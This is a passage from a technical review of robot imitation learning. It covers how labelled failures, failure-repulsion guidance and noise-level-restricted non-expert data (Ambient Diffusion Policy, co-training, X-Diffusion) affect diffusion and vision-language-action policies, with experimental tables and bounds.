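| All demonstrations, no label | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| All, RECAP-style label in the prompt | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| All, ALIGN's label in the prompt | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| All, ALIGN's label in every layer | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The demonstrations with failed tries made hardly any difference without labels, but helped a great deal with the best labelling. The individual steps in the table are less certain, because a success rate of 70 per cent over 30 attempts has a standard error of about 8 points. Wang and colleagues also caution that the results don't establish whether better labels and better use of them each help separately. The main comparison doesn't include a policy cloned from the positive moments alone, which would show whether the policy learned anything from the negative ones.

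Labelling with three classes instead of two did not improve results. With three classes, the policy succeeded in 20.0 per cent of attempts at hanging the key when the label was in the prompt, and in 33.3 per cent when it was in every layer. But the three classes divide the same estimate of progress as the two, so this is not evidence against finer ratings by people, such as π0.7's scores from 1 to 5.

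Another experiment suggests that a policy can ignore text. Wang and colleagues trained one network on three tasks, with the task's name in its prompt. It never unscrewed a bottle cap or hung the key, and it stacked the bowls in 26.7 per cent of attempts. When they also fed the task's category into every layer, the success rates rose to 73.3 per cent for the bottle cap, 50.0 per cent for the key and 80.0 per cent for the bowls.

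### When success does not mean that the actions were good

The easiest label to collect is the outcome of the whole episode, which applies equally to every action in it. For example, an episode might lead through ten of the rooms and count as a success if at least eight choices are right. If the demonstrators choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, 68 per cent of episodes succeed, and 87 per cent of the choices in those episodes are right. Conditioning the policy on "success" therefore raises its accuracy only from 80 to 87 per cent, because the wrong choices in successful episodes are also labelled "success".

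Luck causes a related error. Suppose the rewarded door succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other door 30 per cent, and each record is labelled "success" or "failure". At p = 0.4, two thirds of the "success" records show the rewarded door, so a policy conditioned on "success" picks it with probability 0.67. At p = 0.2 the probability falls to 0.43, and even a policy that always picked the most common door among the "success" records would pick the wrong one. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the label doesn't distinguish good choices from lucky ones.

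Averaging the payments for each door would show that one is worth 0.9 and the other 0.3, and labels based on those averages would always be right. RECAP partly does this, since its value network replaces everything more than 50 steps ahead with an average, but luck within the next 50 steps still affects the label. In the first stage of training, RECAP uses the actual result of the whole episode, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge makes the estimate noisier.

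### A test in which labelled failures made things worse

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, tested plain outcome labels on difficult simulated tasks. Each task contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach, such as a key that turns only anticlockwise or a transparent lid on a box. Language-model agents produced the demonstrations by controlling the robot through simple commands. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two robot models on both successful and failed demonstrations, adding "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to the instruction, and used the success label at test time. They compared these models with ones trained on successes alone for the same number of steps.

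The table shows how many of the task instances each model solved within three attempts:

| Model | New instances (of 31), successes only | New instances, with failures | Training instances (of 62), successes only | Training instances, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | 5 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| π0.5, 50,000 steps | 7 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 | 14 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but adding failures lowered the result in all six comparisons. This happened even on instances from the training data, so the problem was not only generalising to new scenes.

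Xie and colleagues say that their results don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is the fixed number of training steps, because training on failures leaves fewer steps for successes. In their published dataset, the four kinds of task used here have 906 successful recordings and 1,904 failed ones. If the training data had similar proportions, the models saw successful behaviour about a third as often as they would have if trained only on successes. A run that kept the number of steps on successes the same and added steps on failures would separate this effect from any harm done by the failures themselves.

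The labels may also be too coarse. Of the two leading agents' successful first attempts, 87 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and 68 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's contained an error that the agent repaired along the way, so asking the policy for "success" often means asking for a run with a mistake in it. The failed recordings probably contain many correct movements before the trap takes effect. π0.7 addresses this problem with a separate label for mistakes within an episode, but people have to find the mistakes.

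### A separate network for failures

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, give the failures their own action generator. It shares the vision-language part of the model with a second generator that learns only from successful behaviour. The failures come from running the policy itself, so they show the mistakes that this policy tends to make. At each noise-removal step, the method, AFIL, combines the two predictions:

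prediction = success generator − λ × failure generator

λ = α (1 − cosine similarity of the two)

λ is 0 when both generators point in the same direction (a cosine similarity of 1) and rises to 2α when they point in opposite directions. A robot reaching for a cube moves in much the same way whether or not it later drops the cube, so AFIL does not change the action during the reach. ContraDICE has a similar safeguard.

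On five simulated tasks, with 150 attempts each, a policy trained only on successes had an average success rate of 56.0 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also repaired some of the failed attempts with a motion planner, and adding these to the training data raised the average to 70.0 per cent. Guidance with a fixed λ raised it to 74.0, and with an adaptive λ to 80.3. More than half of the total gain therefore came from the extra examples of success. On a task with a bowl, a plate and a spoon, guidance also helped without any corrected data, raising success from 38.6 to 50.7 per cent. A similar comparison for lifting a peg is less reliable, because its baseline figures match the paper's main results for stacking cubes instead of those for lifting a peg.

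The cleanest evidence comes from a real robot picking up a yellow cube. Zheng and colleagues ran the same trained model for 100 attempts, half with guidance and half without. The robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with guidance and 50 per cent without it. Since the weights were the same, the difference must come from how the model used the failure generator. The model had learned from only 50 raw failures and 50 successful or corrected trajectories.

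Too much repulsion hurts performance. The success rate at stacking cubes was 84.7 per cent at α = 1 but 76.0 per cent at α = 5, about the same as without any guidance. Repulsion steers the robot away from a mistake without specifying what to do instead, so a strong push can lead to a different mistake.

AFIL succeeded where plain outcome labels failed, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. Zheng and colleagues tested AFIL on easier tasks, the failures came from the policy itself, and the success generator used none of its training steps on failures. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces VINE, which separates successes from failures at the planning level. The failures train a planner to estimate how likely each sequence of subgoals is to succeed, and a separate policy carries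 out the most promising sequence. Unlike AFIL, VINE learns entirely from recorded human attempts, so it also suits cases where nobody can run a half-trained robot to collect failures.

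## Using non-expert actions only at some noise levels

AFIL and π0.7 use quality information to guide denoising when the robot acts. Ambient Diffusion Policy (Wei and colleagues, June 2026) uses the noise level during training to determine which demonstrations the policy learns from. It trains the policy on expert data at every noise level, but on non-expert data only where the noise is high enough to hide the data's flaws or low enough that the flaws don't matter.

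### Learning to remove noise

The standard form of the policy comes from Chi, Feng and Du (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*. It outputs a chunk of several actions at once, typically the next 16 in the experiments below. Training takes a recorded chunk A₀ and adds random Gaussian noise Z, scaled to a noise level σₜ:

Aₜ = A₀ + σₜZ

A network h receives the noisy chunk, the observation O (such as camera images) and the noise level t, and learns to recover the original by minimising the average of

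‖h(Aₜ, O, t) − A₀‖²

Some versions predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the noise gives the chunk. To act, the policy starts from pure noise, estimates the clean chunk, moves part of the way towards it, and repeats this with less noise each time.

With a squared error, the best estimate is an average of all the recorded chunks that could have produced the noisy one. Plain averaging sent a policy into the wall between two doors when 80 of 100 records showed the right-hand one. Here, the average concentrates on fewer chunks as the noise falls. Suppose the doors are at −1 and +1 and the noisy value is −0.8. At σ = 3, this value gives little information about which door it came from, and the best estimate is 0.54. At σ = 0.3, it almost certainly came from the left-hand door, and the best estimate is −1.00.

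If only 20 of the 100 records showed the right-hand door, the estimate at σ = 3 would change to −0.65, but the estimate at σ = 0.3 would stay at −1.00. The demonstrators' preferences therefore affect the policy at high noise, when it is still choosing a door, while at low noise the policy learns only each door's exact position from the data.

Longer movements show a similar division between the overall plan and the details. Any movement is a sum of slow and fast components. In all the robot datasets that Wei and colleagues examined, the power of a component fell with its frequency f roughly as f^(−α), with α averaging between about 1.5 and 2.3. At α = 2, a component ten times as fast has a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so as it increases, it masks the weaker, fast components first. Under heavy noise, the policy can learn which way to go round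 an obstacle but not how smoothly to move.

### How noise hides the difference between two demonstrators

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, developed the method for images and proved that

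d(P with noise, Q with noise) ≤ d(P, Q) × D / (2σ)

where D is the largest distance between any two points that P or Q can produce. If the expert always walks to the door at +1 and the non-expert to the one at −1, then d(P, Q) = 1 and D = 2. At σ = 5, the bound is 0.2, and the exact distance is 0.16. Anyone who saw only the noisy value could guess who produced it with at most 60 per cent accuracy. At σ = 0.5 the bound is 2, which rules out nothing, and the exact distance is 0.95.

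The bound weakens as chunks get longer. For 16 positions in the plane, with coordinates between −1 and 1, D is 11.3, and guaranteeing a distance of 0.2 requires σ = 28. Wei and colleagues prove a bound that falls faster as noise increases, for the special case where both kinds of chunk are Gaussian with mean zero and stationary, meaning that their statistics don't change over time. The two kinds agree on all frequencies up to some limit, and above it their power follows the power law. Once the noise is stronger than the components at that limit, doubling the noise cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half.

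Their other theorem concerns locality, the reason for using non-expert data at low noise. A network that uses only neighbouring actions cannot pick up a wrong overall plan. For stationary Gaussian data that follows the power law, the theorem limits how much the best estimate of an action changes when the network leaves out everything more than L steps away. The limit shrinks as L grows, but at α = 2 it never falls below half the size of the largest noisy action. The limit doesn't depend on the noise level, so the theorem doesn't show that low noise makes the network more local.

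Real movements don't fit these assumptions well. A robot's actions are not stationary, because their statistics change as it reaches, stops and closes its gripper. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot describe a choice between two doors. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

### One change to the data sampler

For each training example, the sampler first draws a noise level t and then picks a chunk allowed at that level. It can always pick expert chunks, but it can pick non-expert chunks only if t is above t_min or below t_max. The network, the training loop and how the policy acts stay the same.

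Data with jittery movements but a sound plan is used only at noise levels above t_min, and data with good movements for the wrong task is used only at levels below t_max. Between the two thresholds, the policy trains only on expert data.

Users can find the thresholds by trial and error, or train a classifier to recognise expert chunks under noise. An output of 0.5 means that the classifier rates a chunk as equally likely to be expert or non-expert. Wei and colleagues set t_min to the lowest noise level at which the average output for non-expert chunks exceeds 0.45, either for a whole dataset or for each chunk. This test is fairly loose because, even with a perfect classifier, an average of 0.45 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.32 between noised expert and non-expert chunks, so the best guess about a chunk's source could still be right 66 per cent of the time.

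Daras and colleagues choose t_max using a classifier that is given only small crops of an image. The equivalent classifier for robots set t_max to 0 for nearly all the datasets in the largest experiment, so Wei and colleagues chose the t_max values by hand there.

### Co-training with a fixed weight

The main alternative is co-training, which minimises

α × (loss on expert data) + (1 − α) × (loss on non-expert data)

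Here α is a fixed weight, unrelated to the exponent above. Setting α = 1 gives expert-only training, and setting it to the expert's share of the data gives mixed training. Ambient Diffusion Policy in effect varies the weight with the noise level and sets it to 1 between the thresholds.

Co-training is a strong baseline. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) added up to 2,000 simulated trajectories to small sets of real demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block. The best weight raised successes from 2 to 14 out of 20 attempts with 10 real demonstrations, and from 10 to 19 with 50. With 150, the real data alone gave 20 out of 20. The choice of α mattered a great deal, especially with 10 demonstrations. The benefit of adding more simulated data eventually levelled off in simulated versions of the experiment.

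These policies did well partly because their observations showed which source they were in. In a test with two simulators, making the images look identical lowered success because the policy could no longer distinguish which physics applied. Giving it a label for the simulator brought success back up. When the physics was also the same, identical images helped. A fixed weight therefore does less harm when the observation reveals the source, because the policy no longer has to fit both kinds of action in the same state.

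### Controlled experiments

Wei and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks, after searching for the best α and the best thresholds or using the classifier. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Expert-only | Co-training | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, with jittery paths | 57.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Robot arm, with jerky plans | 46.0 | 59.9 | 65.9 |
| Pushing, with data from another simulator | 56.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 |
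| Sorting blocks, with the bins swapped | 61.0 | 22.7 | 93.3 |

In the maze, co-training reached the goal just as often, but its paths were less smooth, with an average squared acceleration of 62.2, compared with 31.0 for Ambient and 31.9 for expert-only training. Wei and colleagues also trained a policy on only the jittery paths above the noise threshold and only the smooth ones below it. It succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, with an average squared acceleration of 29.9. This is the best evidence for dividing the data by noise level, because the policy learned the route from the jittery paths without picking up their jitter.

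The separation was less clean for a robot arm with seven joints, trained on 100,000 smooth plans and a million jerky ones. Ambient's acceleration was 31.4, about a quarter below co-training's 42.7 but far above the 3.9 of expert-only training. Its lead in success rate also shrank to 0.6 percentage points, 91.9 per cent against co-training's 91.3, when each policy generated 100 plans and kept the one with the fewest collisions.

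The pushing task reused data from the 2025 experiments with two simulators. Giving each chunk its own t_min produced the score of 93.5. A single t_min for the whole dataset scored 87.0, too close to co-training's 84.5 to tell them apart with 200 attempts. Using the extra data at low noise as well didn't help, probably because the two simulators differ in the fine details of contact. With 4,000 extra trajectories instead of 2,000, Ambient no longer beat co-training.

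Sorting is the clearest success. With 50 expert demonstrations and 200 that swapped the bins, the results in per cent were:

| Method | Blocks placed in either bin | Placed blocks in the correct bin |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-only | 61.9 | 98.6 |
| Co-training | 87.2 | 26.0 |
| Ambient, extra data at low noise only | 95.0 | 98.2 |

The extra data improved co-training's grasping but worsened its sorting, while Ambient gained only the better grasping. Labelling the sorting direction removed most of Ambient's advantage, raising co-training's overall success to 90.3 per cent, against 92.8 per cent for Ambient with the same label. Restricting the noise levels may add little when people know what is wrong with the data and can label it.

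A policy can also be trained on all the data first and then fine-tuned on expert data alone. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better from an Ambient policy than from a co-trained one. Even without fine-tuning, the Ambient policy often beat the fine-tuned co-trained policy. All these comparisons use the best of several policies saved during each training run, which can distort small differences.

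### Mixed data from many robots

The largest experiment used Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many laboratories and types of robot. One mixture contained 27 selected datasets, and a broader one contained 48 datasets with 1.4 million demonstrations. The expert data came from people steering the target robot.

In one task, the robot opened a drawer, put three unfamiliar objects inside and closed it. With 50 expert demonstrations, expert-only training completed 68.2 per cent of the task on average. Co-training added only 2 to 3 points and did not improve with the broader mixture. The best Ambient policy did 12 per cent better than co-training and benefited from the extra datasets. With 150 expert demonstrations, expert-only training reached 80.1 per cent, so the other data could help less, and using it at low noise no longer helped.

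In the other task, the robot stacked blocks in a tower after training on 35 expert demonstrations. Averaged over 20 attempts per policy, Ambient's towers were 84 per cent taller than those of expert-only training and 33 per cent taller than those of co-training. Co-training used a fixed α of 0.5 in both tasks, without a search for a better value, although the 2025 experiments had shown how much α can matter. Ambient's t_max was not tuned either.

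Reweighting was more important for co-training than for Ambient. Without it, when each dataset counted in proportion to its size, Ambient did at most 9 per cent worse at clearing the table, while the co-trained policies moved too dangerously to test on the robot. With so little expert data in the mixture, a co-trained policy learns fine movements almost entirely from other robots' data. Ambient keeps most of the other robots' data out of the noise levels where it differs from the expert data.

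A separate group, Pace, Dan and colleagues (2025), obtained similar results in *X-Diffusion* with human hands as the non-expert demonstrators. They converted videos of hand movements into robot actions, many of which the robot could not carry out. For example, a simple gripper cannot slide under a plate the way a person's fingers can. Each of five tasks had 5 robot demonstrations and 100 human ones. They trained the policy on human actions only at noise levels where a classifier could no longer recognise them as human.

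On average, this raised success by 16 per cent over the competing methods. It also beat filtering on every task. To build the filtered dataset, Pace and colleagues replayed the human demonstrations on the robot and discarded the half that failed. The robot can therefore learn what to do with an object even from movements it cannot copy. The results for single tasks are uncertain because each had 10 attempts, but the direction was the same in all five.

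### Flaws that noise cannot separate

The method should fail when expert and non-expert behaviour differ at every scale. If the block-sorting demonstrations had also been jerky, they would have taught the wrong bins at high noise and jerky motion at low noise. The safe choice is then to train only on expert data, by raising t_min towards pure noise and lowering t_max to 0. Daras and colleagues describe the same limit for images. A little noise hides blur, but hiding a colour shift or a missing region takes so much noise that hardly any useful information remains.

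Persistent errors are also hard to hide. If a non-expert reaches 2 centimetres too far to the left throughout a 16-action chunk, hiding the error takes four times as much noise as hiding a 2-centimetre error in a single action. That much noise may also hide much of what was worth learning. The method does not correct for differences in the observations either, such as unfamiliar camera images. Wei and colleagues tried adding noise to the images too, without success.

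In the hundred-room example, the action is just the choice of door, so there is no fine detail to separate from the plan. If the policy trains on the non-expert data at high noise, it learns the non-experts' preferences and scores about p. If it uses that data only at low noise, it learns which door to choose from the ten expert records and scores 0.55.

The classifier would not help to choose between these options, because its input includes the action but not the room. Experts and non-experts both use left-hand and right-hand doors about equally often across the building, so it cannot tell the two groups apart even without noise. It would set t_min to 0, which is mixed training. The classifier in X-Diffusion also takes the state as input, but if it memorised the rooms, it would fail in the same way as a memorising discriminator in ISW-BC, and the policy would score 0.55 again.
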